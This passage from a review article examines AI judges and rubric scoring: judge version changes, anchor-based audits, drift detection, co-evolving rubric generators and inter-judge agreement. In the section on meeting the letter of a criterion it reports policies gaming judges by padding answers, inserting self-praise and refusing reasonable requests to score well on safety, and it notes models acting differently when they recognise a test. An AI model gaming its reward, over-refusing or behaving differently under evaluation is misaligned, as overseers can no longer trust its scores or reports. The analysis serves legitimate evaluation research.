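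A higher defect count did not always come with a lower score. Qwen 3.6 cited 0.77 more defects per proposal than Qwen 3.5 but still reached more positive verdicts.

This is some evidence that an upgrade can change which criteria a judge uses in practice. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison between two explanations from the same version, since one version may also mention different faults when it grades a proposal twice. No human checked the coding, although the changes in tone that the coder found correlated with the changes in score.

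None of this tests whether successive versions would write different rubrics, because both versions used the same rubric. The other studies of judge replacement discussed below also keep the criteria or the task fixed. A direct test would need successive versions to each write several rubrics for the same cases, as in the design described earlier for comparing different models.

### Is the newer judge a better one?

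*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with human labels on four datasets. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both gains were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46.3%, slightly below chance, to 61.7%.

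The neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points in accuracy, but judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. If a new judge corrected 40 of the old one's mistakes on LLMBar's 419 pairs and made 40 new ones, its accuracy would be the same even though 80 verdicts had changed.

Better judges were less biased in this study, but still biased. The smallest Qwen model changed its choice in 32% of LLMBar pairs when the two answers swapped places. The MiniMax models did so in 12% to 15%, with the newest at the upper end.

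Newer models also seem to have made little progress in judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had clear preferences, and models have to choose the one the researchers scored higher. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, despite being among the best models at general agentic tasks.

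Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, which is too few to rank them reliably. A judge that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's lead could be partly luck.

A judge that scores near 50% may still have a consistent standard that differs from the researchers'. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of this. When two proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to overvalue how directly each one answered it. In Zhang and Yang's formula, directness would be a criterion with too much weight.

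### Checking a new judge before using it

Zhang and Yang propose an audit that takes about 200 gradings of an anchor set, a fixed collection of work of known quality. The old and new versions both grade the anchors several times. The developer then checks for the three kinds of change in order:

1. If more than half of the new judge's scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, do not use the new judge.
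2. If the two versions agree less on the ranking than either agrees with itself on a second grading, regrade the old work or keep the old judge.
3. If the versions disagree about whether an anchor passes in more than 10% of cases, convert the old scores with a formula fitted to the anchors.

The order matters because a conversion formula fitted to a judge that always reports 7 would seem to work, since its predicted scores would match the new ones almost perfectly.

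Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they tested them on two more pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash. Both new judges could still separate clean proposals from flawed ones, and the audit recommended conversion in both cases.

For the GPT pair, they then checked the recommendation on 220 other proposals. The two versions disagreed about whether 33% of these proposals passed, far more than the 12.5% on the anchors. Conversion reduced the disagreement to 19%, but that still leaves nearly one proposal in five with a different outcome.

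The second check is too sensitive as written. On the anchors, Kendall's coefficient between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for each version against itself. A developer who followed the steps literally would have regraded everything and never reached the conversion that the paper recommends. Qwen would have failed the same check. The check needs a margin so that a slight loss of agreement doesn't force a complete regrade.

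The choice of anchors matters at least as much as their number. For the Qwen and Gemma upgrades, 16 to 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as all 48 at least 94% of the time, provided they included both clean and flawed work. When eight anchors were picked at random, clean and flawed work could not be compared in 62% of trials.

A shop would need its own anchors, including letters that quote the wrong deadline or promise credit that doesn't exist. Results from research proposals would be a poor substitute, because a shift on one task may not appear on another. Qwen had the most consistent shift of the three on proposals but showed no clear shift on the code-review task.

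### Keeping the old judge

A shop that only wants to know whether its letters are improving could avoid version shift by keeping the old judge. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a judge can detect a change in a model without being more capable than that model. The judge has to understand the task well enough to grade it, but if it makes the same errors before and after the change, those errors cancel. Kaplan's basic check is to compare two samples of answers from one unchanged model, which should show no difference.

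Kaplan gives two exceptions. The judge will miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

A judge's errors can also depend on the thing that changed. Suppose the judge scores every letter that apologises one point too high. If half of the letters apologise both before and after an update, each average is 0.5 too high and the comparison is fair. If the share of apologetic letters rises from 20% to 80%, the average goes up by 0.6 even if the letters are no better. Comparing two samples from the same model would not reveal this, since both would contain about the same share of apologies.

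An unchanged judge can also end up giving so many answers the top score that it can hardly detect further improvement. In Kaplan's experiments, a judge that graded answers from 1 to 7 gave a 7 to 97% of the answers from one well-behaved model. The same can happen to a shop whose letters get better every month, so it should keep the letters as well as their scores in order to regrade them later with a better judge.

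### When nobody announces the change

A company that uses a judge over the internet may not know when the provider replaces it. If the average score of the shop's letters suddenly falls, either the letters have got worse or the judge has become stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations by using anchors, which are examples that people have already scored. The current judge regrades an anchor at regular intervals while it grades new work. A change in the shop's letter-writing system can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores grows or shrinks, the judge must have changed.

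The method treats evidence of a change like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap))

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The program sets λ, the size of the bet, before it reads the new grade. If the judge has not changed, the bets break even on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient. For a rubric with a single score, stopping when either gambler's wealth reaches 40 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

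The common alternative is to run an ordinary significance test on recent scores every time a new score arrives. Each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the risks add up. In Li's experiments, this method raised an alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

A second process monitors the scores of new work and raises an alarm when they drop. A stricter judge also lowers these scores, so the alarm may go off before the judge has regraded enough anchors to reveal the cause. Li therefore waits for a set number of further items before attributing the drop to the system. In 60 runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, the method identified the change of judge every time. When a stricter grading prompt caused the drop, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 300 items. On a second task, summarisation, it was right in all 240 runs with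 the stricter prompt.

If the judge and the letters change at about the same time, the method attributes the change in grades to the judge, so a real decline in the letters could go unnoticed for a while. It can also wrongly attribute a change in grades to the letters if the judge has changed only how it grades a kind of letter that the anchors don't include.

When a model also writes the rubrics, a third possible cause of a score change is that the provider may have replaced the generator. The shop could detect this by storing a rubric with each anchor and grading the anchor with both that rubric and a new one. If scores under the stored rubrics stay the same while scores under the new ones change by more than they usually vary between rubrics, the generator is the likely cause. If both change together, the shop should check the judge first.

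## What happens when criteria change during training?

While training a policy on rubric scores, some developers keep adding criteria to the rubric or updating the model that writes it. They do this because a fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves.

### How a rubric score becomes a reward

These methods turn rubric scores into rewards the same way *K2-Horizon* does. The policy writes several answers to one request, and each answer's rubric score serves as its reward. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, all divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

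Suppose the policy writes four refund letters. One meets all the original criteria and scores 7/7, two score 5/7, and one only states the decision and scores 3/7. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Later in training, all four of its letters score 7/7. Every advantage is then zero and the policy learns nothing from them, even if one of the letters promises store credit that doesn't exist.

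The problem starts before the scores are all equal. If three letters get 7/7 and the judge wrongly takes one point off the fourth, the advantages are +0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the fourth. They would be the same if the fourth had scored zero. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so a small judging error can have a large effect.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often all the answers in a group received the same reward. In a run that updated the generator on a fixed schedule, this happened in 27% to 32% of groups up to step 800 and in 44% at step 1,000. With the paper's own method, RACE, it happened in 24.5% of groups, and in nearly all of those every answer scored at least 0.8. Some ties are harmless, since eight correct answers to an easy sum should get the same score. RACE attributes nearly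 identical scores to the rubric when the answers differ in wording or meaning, which would include eight correct answers with different explanations.

A fixed rubric also covers only the faults that somebody foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards answers that say limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks, although one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and the other adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

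They also prove a limit on the harm from missing criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in a training update is at most the total weight of the missing ones, multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit, but adding one that isn't part of the true reward introduces a new error, and the proof gives no way to tell which kind a new criterion is.

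### Adding criteria from current answers

OnlineRubrics, a method by Rezaei and colleagues, starts with a human-written rubric. At each step, the current policy and an older version of it answer the same request, and the model o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers. It writes weighted criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover and merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on new requests with fixed human-written rubrics. On everyday requests, its score rose from 55.4 before training to 61.0 after training with the human criteria alone, and to 63.2 with the added criteria as well. On science and maths, the corresponding scores were 33.6, 39.2 and 41.5. On AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with another model's, the added criteria raised the win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. After a correction for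 answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers.

According to *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), DR Tulu, a system for training research agents, also uses an outside model, GPT-4.1, to write new criteria from the current answers and the existing rubric. The system then filters out criteria that give no useful information. Guan and colleagues tested this method on medical questions, without DR Tulu's training in search and citation. With it, an 8-billion-parameter policy scored 42.3 on HealthBench, compared with 39.5 when an untrained model of the policy's own size wrote the changing criteria. With fixed rubrics, the policy scored 38.9 when that untrained model wrote them and 41.8 when experts did. Changing the criteria therefore helped much less than having a better author.

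### Training the generator alongside the policy

EvoRubric, Guan and colleagues' own method, trains one model to write both answers and criteria. For each request, the model writes eight answers, reads them, and proposes four sets of additional criteria. A copy of the model from before training rejects criteria that are false, unsupported or redundant. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades the answers. The reward for a proposed set is

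reward = agreement + validity + separation − penalties

Validity is the share of proposed criteria that pass the check. Separation is the share of valid criteria that some answers meet and others don't, multiplied by validity. Agreement is the correlation between this set's scores and the average scores from the other sets, counted as zero if negative and multiplied by validity. The penalties are for excessive length and too many criteria.

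Suppose a set has five criteria, four pass the check, three of those four separate the answers, and the correlation is 0.5. Validity is 0.8, separation is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and agreement is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The reward before penalties is their sum, 1.8.

Across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, EvoRubric averaged 56.3, compared with 53.2 for criteria that changed but came from an untrained generator and 52.9 for fixed rubrics. With a 14-billion-parameter model, EvoRubric averaged 61.1 and both alternatives averaged 59.1. When Guan and colleagues stopped rewarding the model for its criteria, its HealthBench score fell from 45.1 to 41.6, which suggests that training the generator accounts for much of the gain.

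The similarly named EvoRubrics, by Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, gives the two roles separate sets of trainable weights on top of one base model and updates both at every step. The generator's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- how widely its rubric spreads the answers' scores
- how much its criteria differ from one another
- how similar the rubric is to a human-written reference rubric
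- how much the answers improve, by the reference rubric, after the policy revises them using the generated one

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, use no human rubrics or labels. Their method trains one model in two roles, switching between them every 50 steps. The generator's reward depends on a pair of answers, one of which the system assumes is better:

reward = 0.7 × (score of better answer − score of worse answer) + 0.3 × format

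The format score is 1 if the judge can read the rubric's layout and 0 if not. A readable rubric gets a higher reward when it scores the two answers further apart. For example, it gets a reward of 0.51 if it scores them 0.9 and 0.6, but 0.30 if it scores both 0.9. Some pairs match a current answer with one from earlier in training, on the assumption that the current answer is better. The trained policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5% when the untrained model wrote the rubrics and 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote them.

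RACE replaces EvoLM's fixed schedule with one that switches to training the generator when too many groups get nearly identical high scores, and switches back when the generator stops improving. RACE averaged 73.0% on eight of the benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM, but Chen, Jiang and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier reports.

The methods differ in how much they hold fixed:

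| Method | Author of the new criteria | Fixed during training |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini | Human-written criteria, the author, the judge |
| DR Tulu's method, as tested on medical questions | GPT-4.1 | The author, the judge |
| EvoRubric | The policy | Base rubrics, the validity checker, the judge |
| EvoRubrics | A generator that shares the policy's base model | Reference rubrics, the judge |
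| EvoLM and RACE | The policy | The judge |

### From "accurate" to "144"

Li and colleagues also found that the share of criteria that were only short labels fell from 21.9% before training to 0.3% after, while the share that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained generator put 80% of the weight on a single criterion that gives the answer, 144. The judge, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, then only has to look for that number instead of checking a proof.

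Whether this refines the goal or changes it depends on what the user wants. Someone ordering a fence needs the number, but a pupil learning the method needs the explanation, and the rubric leaves little weight for that. The generator could also put a wrong value in the rubric, and the judge would then penalise correct answers. EvoLM's reward for the generator checks only whether the rubric separates the two answers in the expected direction, not whether the value is correct.

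People also revise their criteria as they read more work, which raises the same question. One test is to rank a set of answers with the old and new rubrics and see which ranking is closer to that of people who know what the answers are for. Li and colleagues ran a similar test. On HealthBench, the trained generator's rubrics ordered pairs of answers the same way as the physicians' rubrics 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the untrained model's. On research questions, the figures were 59.3% and 57.2%.

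This looks more like refinement than a change of goal, but the improvement is small, and part of it may come from criteria that suit the judge. On RewardBench 2, the trained rubrics raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a larger judge from the same family, from 39.7% to 62.4%. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a judge from another company, fell from 30.1% to 28.7%, although it improved on JudgeBench.

### Measuring semantic drift

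A criterion can also change in practice while its text stays the same. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift and give three causes. The answers may improve, so that meeting "is factually accurate" comes to depend on fine details rather than on avoiding gross errors. The policy may start to satisfy the criterion's wording without fulfilling its purpose. Or the judge may change because the developer is training it too. They cite EvoLM as direct evidence of the first cause, but the text of EvoLM's criteria changed, so it doesn't fit their definition.

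They propose to measure drift on a frozen set of answers:

Drift(c, t) = 1 − corr(sₜ, s₀)

Here s₀ contains the answers' scores on criterion c at the start of training, and sₜ contains their scores at step t. Suppose a judge scores five refund letters for clarity on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Scores of the five letters | Spearman correlation with start | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | – | – |
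| Two neighbouring pairs swap places | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Every score rises by 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0 |

Like any correlation, the measure cannot detect leniency, as the last row shows. It also needs a second grading at the start to show how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Shan and Shao suggest that developers rewrite the rubric or call in human auditors when the correlation falls too far, but they describe the measure as a proposal whose "empirical validation remains open".

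A bigger limitation is that the measure can detect only the third cause. If the answers and the judge are both frozen, the scores can change only by chance, however much the policy's new answers exploit the wording. All the methods in the earlier table freeze the judge. The measure is more useful when a provider replaces the judge, or for a system like DeepSeek-V4, in which the policy is also the judge and trains in both roles.

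A developer could extend the measure by scoring the frozen answers with the whole rubric the generator writes at step t. A rise in the scores would show that the standard had changed, but not whether it had improved.

### Meeting the letter of a criterion

Training makes a model produce more of whatever scored well, whether or not it served the criterion's purpose. If the judge accepts "this is against our policy" as a reason for a refusal, the model will write more letters like that, although they explain nothing to the customer.

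Shan and Shao describe three forms of this problem, based on their reading of the literature. The policy may pad answers to make them look complete. It may meet one criterion at the expense of another, for example by refusing reasonable requests in order to score well on safety. Or it may repeat the rubric's own words, as in "I have ensured safety". Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers began to include self-praise, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the judge.

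New criteria can close such gaps. If the current policy's answers contain self-praise and the older version's don't, comparing them can reveal the habit, and the next rubric can penalise it. OnlineRubrics prompts o3-mini for criteria that distinguish helpful answers from those that game the system. One resulting criterion requires an answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which few people would think to include beforehand. This shows that the method can produce suitable criteria, but not how much gaming they prevented.

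### Does the standard follow the policy?

In their survey, Chen and colleagues welcome criteria that a model generates and revises as it improves, describing them as a source of growth rather than an outside constraint. The worry is that a standard based on the policy's own answers will shift with those answers even when they get worse.

EvoLM treats a policy's later answers as better than its earlier ones, so it rewards rubrics that score the later answers higher. If the later answers contain self-praise and the earlier ones don't, a rubric that favors self-praise could earn a high reward. Training would then reinforce self-praise, even though the method was supposed to catch it.

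RACE has a similar weakness. It stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from groups where the rubric seemed to fail, and rewards a new rubric according to

reward = gap under the new rubric / gap under the old rubric

with the result limited to between −1 and 1. (The program uses 0.05 for the old gap if it is smaller than that.) If the old gap was 0.10, a new rubric with a gap of 0.05 in the same direction earns 0.5, and one that reverses the order by 0.05 gets −0.5. So if the old rubric wrongly preferred a padded answer, a new rubric that corrects the mistake is penalised.

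These are possible failures, and neither team reports that they occurred. EvoRubric does provide some evidence that criteria gradually get worse. Annotators checked its stored criteria for 20 medical requests and found that the share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% after the first pass through the training data to 5.1% after the fourth. Without the validity checker, it rose from 12.1% to 39.1%. A fixed check therefore helps a lot, but it doesn't stop errors from building up.

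EvoRubrics provides the most useful comparison, because Ding and colleagues also trained a version without the reference rubrics. All the training used medical questions. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter model's results on two medical tests (a hard subset of HealthBench, and RaR-Medicine), a test of general conversation (MT-Bench) and a test of following instructions with several constraints (FollowBench). MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the rest are percentages.

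| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| Changing rubrics, with references | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| Changing rubrics, no references | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without the references, the policy improved on HealthBench but fell well below the untrained model on the other three tests. We would expect this if the standard had become too narrow. But the fixed reference rubrics led to nearly the same losses, so changing the criteria can't be the whole explanation. Changing the rubrics while tying them to a human standard gave the best results. These are single runs, and the same model acted as judge in training and testing, so the differences may be less reliable than they look.

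### Tests from outside the loop

A benchmark for rubrics can't settle the question, because higher scores on it don't reliably lead to a better policy. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a conventional reward model called Skywork chose the better answer 86.4% of the time on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics. Yet the policy trained with Skywork averaged 59.7%, nearly ten points below EvoLM's. The test has to score the policy's answers against a standard that wasn't used in training.

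Maths and coding benchmarks meet that requirement, since a program can check the answers, but they are little help in judging a refund letter. EvoLM's lead of 1.8 points over the untrained generator came entirely from two coding benchmarks. On the other ten, EvoLM's average was slightly lower than the generator's, and on AlpacaEval, the test closest to ordinary writing, the score fell from 45.9% to 42.2%. These results are weak support for changing criteria in the open-ended tasks that most need rubrics.

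Human-written rubrics for new questions are a better test, especially with a different judge from the one used in training. OnlineRubrics and EvoRubric both raised scores on such tests, so their standards had not drifted far from human ones by the end of fairly short training runs. But a rubric written before training, like any fixed rubric, may miss a new trick such as self-praise.

Blind comparisons by people can catch such tricks. Guan and colleagues had three annotators compare answers to 50 medical questions. The annotators preferred EvoRubric's answers overall on 24 questions and those of the policy trained with GPT-4.1's criteria on 19, a difference that could easily be chance. EvoRubric's answers were clearly more concise and relevant, but they were no more accurate and won less often on completeness.

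A stronger test would be to train one policy with fixed rubrics and another with changing ones, save copies of both at intervals, and have experts compare their answers without seeing either set of rubrics. If the experts increasingly prefer the policy trained with changing rubrics, the new criteria are catching things that the fixed rubrics miss. If that preference shrinks or reverses as training continues, the changing rubrics are moving away from the experts' standards.

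## Does agreement among judges show that the criteria are good?

A developer can have several models grade the same work with the same rubric and see whether their verdicts match. This is cheaper than blind comparisons by experts and needs no human labels, so it can be done for every new rubric. Different judges will probably interpret a vague criterion differently, so agreement suggests that the criterion is clear. But judges trained on similar data may make the same mistakes and agree on the wrong verdict.

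*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a pitch deck for a Chinese tutoring start-up that got 9.9 out of 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.3 from Claude 4.5 Opus, which praised its formatting and growth figures. Both missed that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the judges had to write down background knowledge on the subject before grading, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The judges agreed less, but two of them had identified serious problems.

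Lower agreement doesn't prove that grading has improved, though. When the three judges each wrote their own rubric, their scores had an average correlation of only about 0.24. The correlation rose to about 0.62 when they shared just the names of five dimensions and still wrote their own criteria. Judges with different rubrics may disagree because they are measuring different but reasonable things.

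### A clearer criterion with the same accuracy

Suppose two judges check ten refund letters against the criterion "gives a reason", and the shop has asked the customers whether they got an adequate reason. Four letters name the condition the customer failed to meet, four say only that a refund is "against our policy", and two give no reason. Two of the customers who got the policy letters had read the policy before buying, so they accept that as an adequate reason.

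| Letters | Customers | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Both judges after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 that name the condition | met | met | met | met |
| 2 that cite a policy the customer had read | met | met | not met | met |
| 2 that cite a policy the customer had not read | not met | met | not met | met |
| 2 with no reason | not met | not met | not met | not met |

At first, the judges agree on six of the ten letters, a kappa of 0.29, and each is right about eight. A model then amends the criterion so that citing company policy is enough. The judges now agree on all ten letters, a kappa of 1, but each is still right about eight. Ruling that citing policy is *not* enough would have had the same effect. The customers care about whether they had read the policy, and neither wording captures that.

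The shop also can no longer use disagreement to find mistakes. Before the change, the judges disagreed about four letters, and a person could have found every mistake by reading those four. The two remaining mistakes are on letters the judges now agree about.

### Rewriting disputed criteria

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this kind of clarification on three datasets: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and general conversation (USR). People had written the original rubrics, so the study tests a model's edits to criteria rather than rubrics it wrote from scratch. The procedure had four steps:

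1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into smaller criteria. With HealthBench's 34 existing categories, this made 75 criteria.
2. Five judges applied the criteria to a fifth of the data and explained their verdicts. Three were Claude models, and the others were GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.
3. For each dimension of quality, a program selected the criteria on which pairs of judges disagreed most often, up to five and never more than half.
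4. The editor rewrote each selected criterion once, using the disputed cases and the judges' explanations. It added examples if the judges had unanimously passed some cases and failed others.

The judges then graded the rest of the data under six versions of the rubrics, which took 129,770 requests. In the control version, the editor rewrote the same number of criteria (23), chosen at random from those the program had not selected. Adding examples or context can raise agreement whichever criteria are edited, so without this control, higher agreement would not show that disagreement was a good way to choose which criteria to edit.

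Han and Kim decided in advance that a rise in Krippendorff's alpha would count only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The table compares the edited rubrics with the originals. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's coefficient for SummEval, Spearman's for USR, and an F1 score for HealthBench. The F1 score measures how well the judges' majority verdicts match the physicians'.

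| Dataset | Change in alpha among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, alpha was also 0.074 higher than with the control edits, so disagreement helped find criteria that the judges read differently. But agreement with the experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither measure met the preset standard.

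Given these intervals, the edits may still have affected agreement with people. Ignoring ties, each additional pair in a hundred that matches the experts' order raises Kendall's coefficient by 0.02. The SummEval interval therefore allows anything from a loss of nearly two pairs in a hundred to a gain of about one, so a large benefit is unlikely. On HealthBench, the interval suggests a loss, but it was not significant after correction for the nine main comparisons (p = 0.155). On USR, the judges' agreement may well have risen, but by less than 0.05.

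HealthBench was a weak test because the editor rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the graded cases. Alpha on those cases would have had to rise by about 0.33 to raise overall alpha by 0.05.

On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after edits to the disputed criteria than after the control edits, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. Every interval for these differences included zero. The editor had also attached examples to 16 of the control criteria but 12 of the disputed ones, which may explain part of the gap. Han and Kim's explanation is that an editor without human labels can't know which reading the annotators had in mind. They suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

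Their preliminary checks also included a case where two judges agreed on a clearly wrong verdict. One criterion required that an answer contain no follow-up questions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an answer that consisted entirely of them. Haiku correctly explained that the answer failed, but still gave the verdict "met".

### Dropping disputed criteria

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same signal but discard the disputed criteria. They estimate how consistently judges can apply a criterion with

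measurability = (1 + outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + outputs graded)

A threshold of 0.80 keeps a criterion if the judges agree on nine of ten outputs (10/12, or 0.83) and drops it if they agree on eight (9/12, or 0.75). At this threshold, kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743 on a set of legal tasks. On two sets of financial tasks it rose to 0.97, but there the reference labels came from a language model, and fewer than half of the criteria were kept.

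Discarding a criterion and rewriting it have different effects, which is why the legal result seems to conflict with Han and Kim's. Suppose the refund rubric has three other criteria, on which both judges are always right. Each judge then gives 40 verdicts over the ten letters.

| Rubric | Agreement | Accuracy | Checks for a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 95% | yes |
| "Gives a reason" rewritten | 100% | 95% | yes |
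| "Gives a reason" dropped | 100% | 100% | no |

Dropping the criterion raises accuracy without correcting any verdicts, just as removing the hardest question from an exam raises the average mark. It also allows a letter that gives no reason to get full marks.

The rise to 0.743 therefore shows that judges apply the surviving criteria more as people do, but not that the shorter rubric measures legal work better. Chen and colleagues call consistent judging "necessary but not sufficient" for experts to endorse a criterion. On the legal tasks, a criterion's measurability correlated at only 0.127 with agreement with the human labels, explaining less than 2% of the variation in that agreement between criteria. The judges were also still more lenient than people, giving positive verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% in the human labels.

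Neither study fairly compared dropping disputed criteria with rewriting them. That would require dropping them from one copy of a rubric, rewriting them in another, and testing which copy's total scores better predict experts' overall judgements.

### Low agreement with an accurate ranking

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with direct comparison on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. For each task, practising lawyers either scored the answers with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better answer in each pair. Rankings from the direct comparisons had an average Spearman correlation of 0.908 with the intended order of quality, compared with 0.150 for rankings from the rubric scores.

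The gap was much smaller for individual decisions. Direct comparison favoured the intended answer 66.9% of the time and rubric scoring 54.2%. Pooling many decisions widened the gap. Each pair of quality levels in a task had 17 comparisons on average, and if the lawyers' errors were independent, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time.

Two lawyers who compared the same two levels preferred the same one only 55.3% of the time. Independent judgements with 66.9% accuracy would match about 55.7% of the time, so this low agreement is what we would expect if the lawyers' errors were mostly independent and cancelled out. (The lawyers usually saw different answers at each level, which also lowers agreement.)

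If a rubric misses what separates good work from excellent work, combining scores from more graders only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Answers from different quality levels got the same points on a criterion about three quarters of the time.

The contrast between 0.908 and 0.150 still makes rubrics look worse than they probably are. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer meant to be better was also longer. When the researchers regenerated the weaker answers to make them longer than the excellent ones, the lawyers' preference for the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time at equal length, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. But those two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the lengthened answers may also have had better content.

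All eight model judges that Yang and colleagues tested also did better with direct comparison than with the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the intended answer 89.0% of the time with direct comparison and 46.5% with the rubric. However, a judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored about 99%.

### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A single judge can also give consistent scores that are wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models grade 300 answers three times with the same rubric. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, but at 0.531 with each other. Llama was more consistent but further from the human scores, exceeding them by an average of 23 points out of 100. Both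 judges are old, and all the answers came from the even older GPT-2, so the figures are weak evidence of how current judges grade good work.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4. Five judges and three people graded answers in eight Indian languages using the same criteria. The table gives the average correlation between two graders of each kind.

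| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The gap was smaller for the third criterion, task quality. The study classes only this criterion as objective, because a grader can verify the requirements it covers.

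Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that adding more judges of this kind would never bring a panel up to the level of a human rater on the first two criteria, but by their estimates it would come close. Converting the angles they report into correlations gives about 0.40 between an unlimited panel and the average of two people on linguistic acceptability, compared with 0.43 for a third person. On hallucinations, the figures are 0.43 and 0.44. A single judge reaches only about 0.25 and 0.29, respectively, so a panel is well worth having even if its members share some errors.

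### What agreement can establish

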